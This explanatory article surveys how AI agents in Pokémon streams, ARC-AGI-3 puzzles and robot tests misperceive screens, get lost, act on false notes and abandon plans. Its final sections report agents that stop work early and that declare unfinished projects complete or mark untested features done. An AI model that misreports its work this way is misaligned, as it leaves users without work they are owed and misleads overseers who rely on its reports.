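In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches to open the way. Viewers who wrote up the Claude runs attributed the months Opus 4.6 spent there to poor vision. They reported that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could detect the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many squares for that. It began to reason that there might be no switch.

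Another viewer, who had watched Opus 4.6 closely, disagreed. This viewer said the model often noticed that one tile looked different and wrote down several guesses about it, sometimes including a switch. More often it took the tile for an item, and it tended to ignore items. If it ruled that out, it called the tile floor decoration. Sometimes it planned to find the target before moving the boulder, but then it got distracted by a ladder and went back to bumping into walls. A child playing in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either, but a child looking for somewhere to put a boulder would try the one odd-looking tile first.

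The second account has better evidence. If Opus 4.6 wrote that the tile might be a switch, it saw the tile. At one point it noted what a switch looked like, and the note helped with the next puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. That description would not have helped if the model could not see the switches. The note worked much like the line of text an experimenter would add to tell poor perception from poor reasoning. The main weakness of this account is that it rests on one viewer's memory of a very long stream, and the viewer was less sure about Opus 4.5.

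Mistaking a switch for an item counts as visual misperception on either account, but the accounts differ on the cause. If the problem was purely visual, better vision would fix it for good. If Opus 4.6 saw the tile but drew the wrong conclusion, the same mistake could recur wherever an important object looks unimportant. Opus 4.7's run gives some support to the second explanation. In one puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

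The easiest way to find out would be to tell Opus 4.6, in one extra sentence, that the round tile is a switch, then let it try the later puzzles. If it still failed as often, the problem was its reasoning about boulders. If it succeeded, it had been failing to identify the tile, and its written guesses would show how often it had noticed the tile at all.

### Reading computer screens

Benchmarks of computer use have larger samples than a game stream. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks taken from professional desktop software. In each, the model gets a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction, and has to locate the right button or menu. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the targets take up less than 0.1% of the screen on average. The average target therefore covers at most about one and a half patches when the screenshot is shrunk to 1,560 patches, and at most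 nearly five under the higher limit introduced with Opus 4.7.

OSWorld-Verified tests models on whole tasks on a live computer, such as editing a document or managing files, with up to 100 actions per task. The results below are for three successive models, all from the first half of 2026.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools | ScreenSpot-Pro, with tools | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.0% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
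| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 87.9% | 83.4% |

Both figures for Opus 4.6 are second-hand. The first comes from longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and the second from besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The second is so much higher that it almost certainly refers to a run with tools. The first two OSWorld scores come from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, which also gives 75.0% for GPT-5.4.

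Without tools, the failure rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 31% for Opus 4.6 to 17.7% for Opus 4.8, and most of the drop came with Opus 4.7. The gain from tools also shrank, from 14 points for Opus 4.6 to under 6 for Opus 4.8. The tools let the model run Python code to crop and enlarge part of a screenshot. This makes up for a low resolution limit, so it makes sense that the tools help less once the limit is higher. On a visual acuity test by XBOW, a security company, longform.social reports that scores rose from 54.5% for Opus 4.6 to 98.5% for Opus 4.7. A rise that large may mean that much of the test used details just too small for the old limit.

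OSWorld is a less direct measure of how well a model reads the screen, because an agent can also fail its tasks through bad planning. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed a bug in its zoom tool and raised the amount of text the model could write per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested older models and found that it had been under-reporting their scores, so the true gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the last step in the table, is probably smaller than 5.4 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports further gains in computer use over Opus 4.8.

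After the change in resolution, progress was slower on charts. On ChartMuseum, whose questions require visual comparison as well as reading labels, Opus 4.8 scored 75.8% without tools, up from 70.3% for Opus 4.7. On CharXiv Reasoning, which uses charts from scientific papers, Opus 4.8 scored 80.5%, slightly below Opus 4.7's 81.3%. Python tools added about 14 points to Opus 4.8's ChartMuseum score, more than twice the gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

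### What newer models still get wrong

Counting remains weak. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, tested Opus 4.7, and the model passed 2 of 10 tasks on counting objects and 13 of 19 on spatial understanding, but 28 of 30 on reading licence plates. These are small samples from a single run, but they fit Anthropic's guidance, which covers models as recent as Opus 5.5 and still describes Claude's counts and coordinates as approximate.

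Opus 4.7 also still misidentified things in Pokémon Red. It could see the trees that block a path, but it didn't reliably realise that it could cut them down. In Cerulean City it walked past the healing centre, which has "Poké" on its sign, and called it the shop because the roof was blue. Every Claude model makes this mistake at first, because later games in the series give shops blue roofs and healing centres red ones. The model saw the colour correctly, but its memory of those games misled it. It corrected the mistake only after it found a building marked "Mart" and compared it with a screenshot it had saved.

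The strangest case came in the Silph Co. building, where Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt. The door is shaped a little like one, but most people would notice that a conveyor belt makes no sense there. The model had the key card but could not work out where to use it. It eventually left to do something else, and recognised the door only when it came back.

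## Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still get lost, but much less often than the models of early 2025, which lost their way even in places they had already crossed. The models of 2026 can usually repeat a route once they have written it down, but they still have trouble finding one on their own, especially when they have to work out their position from pictures.

### What finding a route requires

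The agent in the invented building has to know which corridor it is in, remember which corridors it has tried, and plan a route to any place it already knows. If it doesn't know where the archive is, it also has to search the rest of the building without skipping rooms or checking the same ones repeatedly.

Ordinary software can plan and search easily when it has a map. Breadth-first search marks every square one move from the agent, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. Tracing the marks back gives the shortest route. On a grid of 400 squares, the search handles each square at most once. To explore unknown ground, a program can repeatedly move to the nearest known square that borders an unknown one and look around. It will eventually see every place it can reach.

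Both methods need an accurate map and a known position, and a language model starts with neither. It has to infer its position from successive screenshots, and its errors build up. If it misjudges one move in fifty, the chance that it has made no mistake after 100 moves is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Recognising a landmark can correct the error, but caves have few landmarks.

*Thinking on Maps* and *Theory of Space* look at these abilities separately. *Theory of Space* (2026) has an agent write out its map at every step and scores each map for perception, consistency, stability and how well the agent has tracked itself. An agent can identify every object correctly and still draw a useless map because it has lost count of its own moves. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) finds that how agents store what they have seen affects their spatial reasoning more than their exploration strategy does. But every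 strategy in that study eventually covered enough ground, so the finding doesn't apply to agents that stop exploring too soon.

### The same places, a few models later

Mt. Moon, a cave in Pokémon, gives the clearest comparison. Landymore reported in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wandered around the cave for nearly 80 hours before it found the ladder it needed. *Research Notes* puts the first crossing at 69 hours. Getting through once did not help much. On a later visit, the model got stuck and used a digging Pokémon to return to the entrance more than 100 times.

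Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, or roughly six hours at its average pace over the first 49,000 steps of its run, compared with 69 hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The known changes to the harness between the two models don't explain the difference, because they either affected later parts of the game or removed advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent hours of that time searching a blank rock wall for another path, which it wrongly believed led to Vermilion City, a later town.

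Newer models also got past other early obstacles with less trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent over a day in Viridian Forest, a maze of trees before the first gym, and days failing to find a ship docked at Vermilion City. Opus 4.5 had little trouble with the forest and circled the city only a few times before walking to the dock. qingze reports that Fable 5, playing FireRed from screenshots alone, caught a Pokémon on the road before the forest at step 313 and reached the town beyond the forest at step 1,381. The steps in between included battles and catching a second Pokémon, and Fable 5 probably remembered part of the route.

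Much of the gain seems to have come from better use of notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote many notes but rarely read them. Opus 4.5 read its notes far more reliably and detected repetition in its recent history sooner. It could repeat a route it had solved and properly recorded.

The Safari Zone, a park containing items that the player needs later, suited this way of working. Opus 4.5 searched it methodically with the help of its notes and finished in about 8,000 steps, though viewers had expected it to get stuck there. The model took the item that lets a Pokémon carry the player across water but left behind the one it would need to move boulders. Much later it had to go back, and it found the place quickly by following its notes.

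The mansion on Cinnabar Island took Opus 4.5 fourteen times as many steps. Switches there open some barriers and close others. The model could not work out which barriers a switch had changed, and it kept recording mistakes. Unlike a written route through the Safari Zone, a correct route through the mansion can become wrong after the next press of a switch. The agent therefore needs a map that it revises as it goes, which is much harder to keep in notes.

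### Boulders and a lost town

Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road, but with difficulty. A player can push a boulder but not pull it, so moving one to a switch means planning where to stand as well as where the boulder should go. This planning probably held Opus 4.7 up for nearly a day on the puzzle whose switch it had already recorded. After it solved a puzzle and noted the solution, it efficiently solved the same puzzle several more times. One viewer also thought Opus 4.7 struggled as much as its predecessors in Rock Tunnel, another cave, even though the harness highlighted the squares it could walk on.

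Fable 5 lost track of a town in the fan-made game, which it had probably never read about. At step 456 it stood in front of a building that it said resembled a healing centre, then walked past. At step 1,570 it accepted a quest and wrote down that the person it needed was in that town's healing centre, but it went back to the villains' base instead. At step 1,968, near the end of the run, it still had a nearby staircase listed as unexplored in its notes and guessed that it might lead to the town.

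The model also kept testing things it had already tested. qingze found the same prompt about crossing water 11 times in the log and counted 17 times the model went in and out of the same room. Even in FireRed it tried walls it should have remembered. But it was not simply going in circles, since 11% of its screens were repeats, compared with 8% in FireRed. It also learned some general rules. After noting that a player can only go down ledges, it never tried to climb one again in FireRed. It had more trouble recording places. By the end of the fan-made game it had invented its own map notation, with symbols for the direction of floor pads, but the map did not include the healing centre.

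Training does not always make an agent better at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents into environments for up to 100 steps with no task and measured how many important places, objects and states they discovered. Some small models got stuck in loops or stopped early. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% on average, but after reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks, its average fell to 18.8%. Rewarding a model for finishing known tasks does little to encourage exploration, so this kind of training could make an agent better at following routes but worse at finding them. The evidence comes from small models, and larger models have improved at Mt. Moon, so any such effect has not outweighed their other gains there.

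### What a map fixes

An agent doesn't have to remember the places it has explored if a map records them as it goes. If the harness also marks the agent's position on the map, the agent doesn't have to infer it from pictures. A path-finding tool can then plan the route, so the model only has to decide where to go. The minimap in GPT-5.1's run through Pokémon Crystal worked this way, and the prompt to explore first kept it nearly complete.

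The models of early 2025 made little use of such help. *Research Notes* gave them coordinates, coloured marks for passable squares and boxes on squares they had already visited. The boxes helped only slightly. Advice to treat a maze as a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before trying the next, got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search Viridian Forest properly for a while. It lost confidence just short of the exit. None of the three models could draw a usable text map, even when the harness supplied data from the game's memory instead of the screenshot, and they were "hopeless" at anything beyond walking in a straight line.

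Later models are much better at using a map given as text. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on grids of 19 by 21 squares. The harness always gave the exact position of the agent and the goal, each move revealed the surrounding squares, and revealed squares stayed on the map. The models could not write code or use tools. Models trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5, reliably reached the goal on all three layouts, but they took longer routes than the shortest possible, which were 24 to 26 moves. Models without such training were inconsistent. Some failures came from a tendency to move up or right, which led to loops.

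Mazes that are visible from the start give a cleaner comparison between generations. In Rodríguez Salgado's *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a model sees a picture of a maze and has to give the exact shortest path, or recognise that there isn't one. These are each model's best scores on 100 mazes.

| Model | Mazes solved from the picture |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% |
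| GPT-5.5 | 96% |

When the experimenter supplied the correct grid as text, Opus 4.7's score rose from 31% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 80%. So most of the Claude failures happened while the models were turning the picture into a grid. Opus 4.7 could already plan a route through a maze once it had an accurate map. Text can represent a small grid, which counts against qingze's suspicion that text may be unable to hold a map at all. The harder part is producing an accurate grid from screenshots.

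GPT-5.5 solves the mazes mostly by writing out a grid and trying paths square by square, much like breadth-first search. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that a high score is not evidence of human-like visual planning. That matters less to an agent that only needs to reach its destination, but the method used about 2,200 tokens per solved maze. With no reasoning allowance, GPT-5.5 solved only 15% of the mazes. On 20-by-20 mazes, it ran into its token limit and solved 4 of 10. A path-finding program would do the same work almost instantly, so an agent that can call one doesn't need to search in text.

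Karten and colleagues' harness for Pokémon Emerald includes a path-finder, yet even their fastest model was slower than the average human. The same models did worse in ordinary coding harnesses, where they often misjudged how far they had got in the game. Karten and colleagues list working out one's position and judging distances among the unsolved problems.

Getting lost is therefore partly an engineering fault when the harness can supply a map, and engineers can fix much of it without waiting for a better model. A game's memory contains exact coordinates and a list of walls, but an unfamiliar building has no such data, so the agent has to make the map itself.

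### Robots in corridors

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. The models received pictures from a camera on the robot and sent commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a separate program already trained to move the legs. Eleven tasks covered mazes, searches, returning to the start from memory and other kinds of spatial reasoning.

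How a model controlled the robot mattered as much as which model it was. Models that had to control the joints themselves mostly failed, and none got a humanoid robot up from the floor. With a trained walking program, they could complete simple navigation tasks. The biggest gains between Claude generations came with Opus 4.5 and then with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested. In between, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the overall score hardly changed.

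Some abilities improved during that plateau while others declined. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, and 11 points higher on returning to the start from memory. On reaching a visible goal behind invisible walls, the score fell from 15% to 3%. Chance could account for much of this apparent loss in replanning, because Berman and colleagues ran about 100 trials per model and condition across all eleven tasks, or roughly nine per task.

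A compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees helped every configuration Berman and colleagues tried. Colouring the picture by distance did not help and slightly hurt the stronger models. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions helped older Claude models but made Opus 4.6 and 4.7 slightly worse, so the newer models were already getting useful information from the images. They conclude that the main bottleneck was keeping track of where the robot was. The compass helps with one part of this by correcting the model's sense of direction at every step, before errors can build up.

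A complete map was not enough without such corrections. In one task, the models received an overhead plan of a corridor but no camera, and had to write all the commands in advance. Mythos Preview did well on a short L-shaped corridor after one example, but on longer courses neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single attempt after twenty practice runs. A move in a text maze always covers one square, but with a robot the model has to estimate how far each command goes, and a small early error puts every later turn in the wrong place.

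The last test took place in a real office, where a model had to steer a physical robot once around a loop of hallways using its camera. Every model failed, whatever harness or help Berman and colleagues provided. Some steered the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others mistook the robot's position, turning it again as if it had already entered a corridor and sending it back the way it had come. These were informal trials, and the failures mixed poor vision with poor memory. A floor plan that showed the robot's live position would help to separate the two, because a missed turn could then no longer be explained by the model losing track of where the robot was.

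## Do newer models still act on beliefs they made up?

Newer models still act on false beliefs they made up, but they seem to do it less often and to give up those beliefs sooner. The size of the improvement is uncertain because nobody seems to have counted false notes across model generations. The best numbers come from puzzle games much shorter than Pokémon.

Over a long run, the harm depends on how often the agent forms a false belief and how long each one lasts. Suppose an agent records 200 claims in its notes, 2% are false, and the agent takes 500 steps to correct each false one. It spends up to 2,000 steps working from a false claim. A model that halves both the error rate and the correction time spends up to 500. Making fewer mistakes isn't enough, because the agent has so many chances to make one in a long run.

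### How a guess becomes a fact

The red key from the invented building shows how this happens. The agent finds the archive door locked, guesses why and writes the guess down. Notes are short, so a word like "probably" easily gets lost. At the next compaction, the harness drops the screenshots of the door and the reasoning in which the agent considered other explanations, leaving the note as the only record of the visit.

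From then on, the harness puts the note into the prompt next to the current screenshot. Nothing marks it as a guess, and an agent with frozen weights has no other memory to compare it with. So the agent searches the second floor for keys, finds none and writes "no red key on the second floor", which is true. It never tries the bell beside the door, because it already has an explanation for the lock in its notes. Each failed search is consistent with both the false belief and the truth, but the growing list of searched floors makes the belief look better established.

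False beliefs usually don't last long if the agent tests them, but a false belief that leads the agent to avoid the test can last the whole run.

qingze saw an almost pure case in an early run of the vision-only harness. A small model running locally wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It trusted the note over the live screen for its remaining 1,800 or more turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The note may even have been true at first, since a character can't walk while a menu is open. The model could have checked it on any of those turns by pressing one button and looking at the next screenshot.

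### Gemini and the tea

Google had described the problem a year earlier, in its account of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5* calls it "context poisoning", meaning that false information about the game state gets into the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. Zhang's harness maintained a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus smaller ones. It had the model summarise its history every 100 turns, and compressed those summaries again every 1,000 turns. A false claim made early on could therefore appear in the goals and in as many as ten summaries, and correcting one copy would leave the others in place.

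In the best-known case, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way. In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original games. Gemini decided several times that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. Failing to find the tea couldn't disprove the belief, because there was always another room to search.

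This belief came from training data rather than the screen. The memory was accurate but was of the wrong game. qingze saw something similar in a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. While playing Pokémon Crystal, the model believed it was in Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, the starting town in Pokémon Red but not in Crystal.

Other beliefs had no such source. Gemini once reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard blocking an entrance move. It also adopted what viewers called the "black-out" strategy. Instead of looking for the way out, it let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to a healing centre, which cost half its money. An earlier Claude model stuck in Mt. Moon came up with the same plan. Blacking out gets a player out of a cave, so the plan appears to work each time, but the player is no further along than before.

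For the second Gemini run, Zhang added a prompt telling the model to act as a player new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this at least partly worked, since the second run avoided several false beliefs taken from other games. The prompt may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge in a few critical places. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the improvement.

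### Opus 4.5 in three buildings

Claude Opus 4.5 had the same trouble in three buildings, each time for a different reason.

The first was the Team Rocket Hideout, where the model had to find an elevator. After hours of searching, it announced that it had found the elevator, but it had mistaken a pair of tables for brown doors. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator at the arrow tiles, where it lost about 9,000 steps. It had seen the real elevator earlier and was right about its direction but wrong about its location.

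The layout may be part of the difficulty. *Gemini 2.5* describes a "topological trap", in which the objective looks close but the only route to it starts with a long detour. One of its examples is the arrow-tile puzzle in this same building. A nearly true belief is hard to give up because every screenshot seems to confirm that the goal is close. That would fit viewers' observation that Opus 4.5 was far more likely to see things that weren't there when it was near its goal.

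The second building was Silph Co., an eleven-floor office where the player needs a card key to open the doors. The key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 was convinced, more firmly than any other Claude model, that items on the ground were worthless. The harness labelled each item or character on the screen with text, so the model didn't have to rely on the picture alone. Even so, Opus 4.5 usually failed to notice the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, then picked up the key on one trip for no reason that viewers could identify.

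The belief kept Opus 4.5 from finding evidence against it, because the model could learn that an item on the ground was useful only by picking one up, and it saw no point in doing so. Testing the belief would have taken a few steps, while the building took 50,000. The same belief may explain why the model left an item in the Safari Zone that it later had to go back for.

The third building, the mansion on Cinnabar Island, took 112,000 steps, and Opus 4.5 had almost the opposite problem there. It constantly tested its beliefs about the barriers because it kept walking up to them. But it couldn't connect what it found with the switches it had pressed, so each test tended to produce another wrong note. Its correct notes were also much less useful because it couldn't tell them from the wrong ones. When it finally found the key, viewers attributed it to luck.

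The next model, Opus 4.6, got through Silph Co. and the mansion far faster, and luck can't plausibly explain all of the difference. Better memory of the game might explain some of it, since viewers report that later Claude models sometimes recalled that the Silph Co. key was on the fifth floor.

Opus 4.7 still sometimes saw the goal object where it wasn't, but much less often than earlier models, possibly just because its vision was better. Its handling of the game's trainers, who start a battle when the player walks in front of them, is clearer evidence of better understanding. Opus 4.5 treated these battles as chance events, while Opus 4.7 understood the rule and avoided the trainers it could see.

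### 160 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 records a model's reasoning alongside its moves, which makes it easier to see where beliefs go wrong. It consists of 135 handmade, turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for people who completed the same level, so a false theory lowers the score even if the model eventually drops it.

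ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures in 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, wrote out the correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. People then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to observe individual effects correctly but hold a false belief about how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which action turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply the paint, but it never connected the two observations. In another game, it found the right move at step 23, which was to turn a piece and then place it. By step 60, it was pursuing the wrong target and tracking a sign of progress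 that it had made up.

The second failure was to mistake the game for a familiar one. The models took the puzzles for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others, and then wasted actions following rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Gemini made a similar but more understandable mistake about the tea, since Pokémon Blue and FireRed are nearly the same game.

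The third was to win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The model did test this belief, and the test passed because the level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. The model then treated the theory as proven. On the second level, which required matching and pushing shapes, it concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

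Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 more often named the right idea, but it kept considering others and tended not to stick with one long enough to use it. In a game about mirror images, it identified the reflection and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Only Opus 4.7's pattern is a clear case of acting on a made-up belief.

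ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 160 runs showed each failure, so its ranking of the failures is only a judgement. The GPT-5.5 reasoning came from a special run, because the model returned no reasoning in the scored run. In *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Decoder expected the analysis to help critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding, but their case looks weaker now than it did in the spring.

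### What later models got right

Newer models have since played the same games under ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
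| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The last two results, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting because the testing window was short, while Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 62.7% at its maximum setting and 54.8% at "high". The gap between Astra's two scores is small compared with the rise from under 1% in the spring.

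The scores don't show which of the three failures went away, but ARC Prize's notes on individual runs give some indication. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 stated the rule of the mirror game by the fifth frame and cleared the first level in 24 actions. In a maze game, it worked out that switches connected the passages and cleared three levels. Opus 4.7 had taken 295 actions and restarted 17 times in that game without working out which object it controlled.

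According to the earlier analysis, Opus 4.7 read the mirrored movement correctly at step 4, but the later one reports that it needed 136 actions for the level and never stated the rule. The analyses may describe different runs. The discrepancy may also show how much judgments of a model's understanding depend on who reads the log.

Opus 4.8 also won more early levels but gave the wrong reasons for its wins. ARC Prize calls this a new failure that Opus 4.7 didn't get far enough to make, although the teleporting character in the earlier analysis looks like an example of it. The failure most likely became more common because Opus 4.8 won more often, which gave it more chances to draw the wrong lesson from a win.

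ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's performance to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model turned the games into algebraic notation and formed equations for reflections, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before. Astra went further, writing notes in its own shorthand for the positions of objects, the location of each control and the order of its planned moves. One line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced.

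False notes about the player's position are less likely to last than false notes about what items are worth. If the model writes that the player is at a given square facing west, the next frame will show whether that's wrong, but no single frame can disprove a note that items on the ground are worthless.

ARC Prize also observes that the newest models, once they understand a game, generally play it about as efficiently as people do. If so, Astra probably missed most of its points in games it hadn't understood, or had understood and then lost track of. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that preserves its reasoning, which suggests that it had understood the games and then lost track.

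OpenAI had already argued something like this about the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the model's attempts and traces much of the confusion to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

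That fits the mechanism, because a model that can see its conclusion but not the grounds for it can't tell a guess from a finding, so it either trusts the conclusion blindly or starts over. OpenAI changed both settings together, so it's unknown how much of the reported result came from retained reasoning, and the company had an interest in showing its model at its best. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The early scores probably made the models look more confused than they were, but later models still did far better without those settings.

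It may also be relevant that, on the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with it set to "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private works through more of the problem in visible text, which the harness keeps.

None of this carries over directly to a game that lasts for weeks. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The false beliefs described above lasted hundreds of steps at most, while the one about floor items lasted tens of thousands.

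### What reduces the failure

The remedy with the best evidence is using a better model, because ARC Prize ran all the models on the same games with the same harness. There is much less evidence for the other remedies.

qingze's answer to the small model was a rule in the prompt. It describes the notes as "your own past guesses, not ground truth". If they claim that the model is stuck or the game has frozen, the model should treat this as a hypothesis, read the screen afresh and take one concrete action. Fable 5 played FireRed under this rule and never fell into such a trap. But it is a far stronger model than the one that did, and qingze didn't run either of them both with and without the rule. Fable 5 might have ignored a false note anyway.

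The rule also can't help when the agent's beliefs are sound. In Pokémon Crystal, under the same prompt, Fable 5 worked out that a player can only go down ledges, tried the gaps one after another and wrote down each failure, but it never got past the first route. Telling an agent in this position to doubt its notes may make it repeat work it has already done.

An experimenter could test the rule cheaply by planting a false note in an agent's file, such as "items on the ground are worthless", and counting the steps until the agent deletes it or acts against it. Running this with and without the rule, on an old and a new model, would measure how long false beliefs last. The game streams give only indirect evidence of this. The small local model would be a good place to start because it costs little to run.

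Using a second model as a checker has a mixed record. In Zhang's harness, another copy of Gemini read the same context as the player every 25 turns, criticised its play and tried to point out hallucinations. Yet *Gemini 2.5* names this checker as one source of the fixations. A critic that reads the same poisoned summaries, and was trained on the same data about the tea, has little to help it catch the error. Hershey's harness for Claude once had a critic too, but he removed it, and later models got further without it. That suggests stronger models can do without a critic, but it doesn't show that the critic never helped.

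Checking works better when the checker has evidence other than the notes. For example, a saved screenshot let Opus 4.7 tell the healing centre from the shop in Cerulean City because it recorded what the model had seen rather than what it had concluded. GPT-6 Astra built a more thorough check when ARC Prize let it write and run code in a different harness. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to solve the maze and handle the combat and patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize gives no result for the game without that script, so how much the script helped is unknown. The method also requires rules exact enough to predict the next frame, which an unfamiliar website often lacks.

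## Do newer models still abandon their plans?

Newer models still abandon workable plans, though they have largely stopped doing so because their context window is nearly full. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish in that situation, and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not. The models of 2026 still give up early on long enough tasks and present unfinished work as complete. They leave dead ends sooner than older models did, but also leave problems they could have solved.

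The agent that has to search five floors for the ledger can abandon its plan in three ways. It can stop early, searching two floors and reporting that it hasn't found the ledger. It can falsely report that it has finished, searching two floors and saying it searched the whole building. Or it can drop a workable plan for another, leaving the second floor half searched to try the fifth. The opposite error is to repeat a failed plan, such as searching the same empty room twelve times.

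An agent can reduce one of these errors by making more of the other. Say each attempt at a solvable puzzle has a 20% chance of success and the agent gives up after five failures. It will abandon about 33% (0.8^5) of solvable puzzles. If it allows itself 20 attempts, that falls to about 1%, but it wastes 20 attempts on every puzzle its approach can't solve. To reduce both errors, it has to distinguish a plan that needs another try from one that will never work.

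### Context anxiety

Engineers at Anthropic noticed that some models began wrapping up their work as they approached what they took to be their context limit. They called this "context anxiety", and Sonnet 4.5 showed it strongly. *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (Bhat and He, 2026) reports that the model sometimes stopped with space left in its context window.

Compaction wasn't enough to prevent this, because the same agent continues with a shortened history. The engineers therefore added context resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent that reads a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. A reset uses extra tokens and time, and the new agent starts with only the information in the file.

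Anthropic's accounts differ on how completely the behaviour went away with Opus 4.5. The post about the harness says the new model "largely removed" it, while *Scaling Managed Agents* says it was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Bhat and He also report that the behaviour disappeared, and add that the resets were by then harmful because they slowed the agent and sometimes discarded cached context by mistake.

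The weakest wording is probably the safest to rely on. It comes from the engineer who removed the resets and then ran whole builds as single sessions with compaction. The other two accounts cite the episode as evidence that harnesses go out of date, and both present a product designed around that idea. None of the three accounts reports how often either model stopped early, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the evidence is cleaner than most of the Pokémon record. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in the harness it had built for Sonnet 4.5, so the change of model explains the improvement, not a change of harness.

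### Unfinished work declared done

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, an agent built software over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. Later sessions sometimes saw that a lot of work existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's own post. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes the remedy. A first agent listed the features and set up files for tracking progress, and later sessions used these to work incrementally. The feature list makes it harder for a later session to mistake partial work for a finished project.

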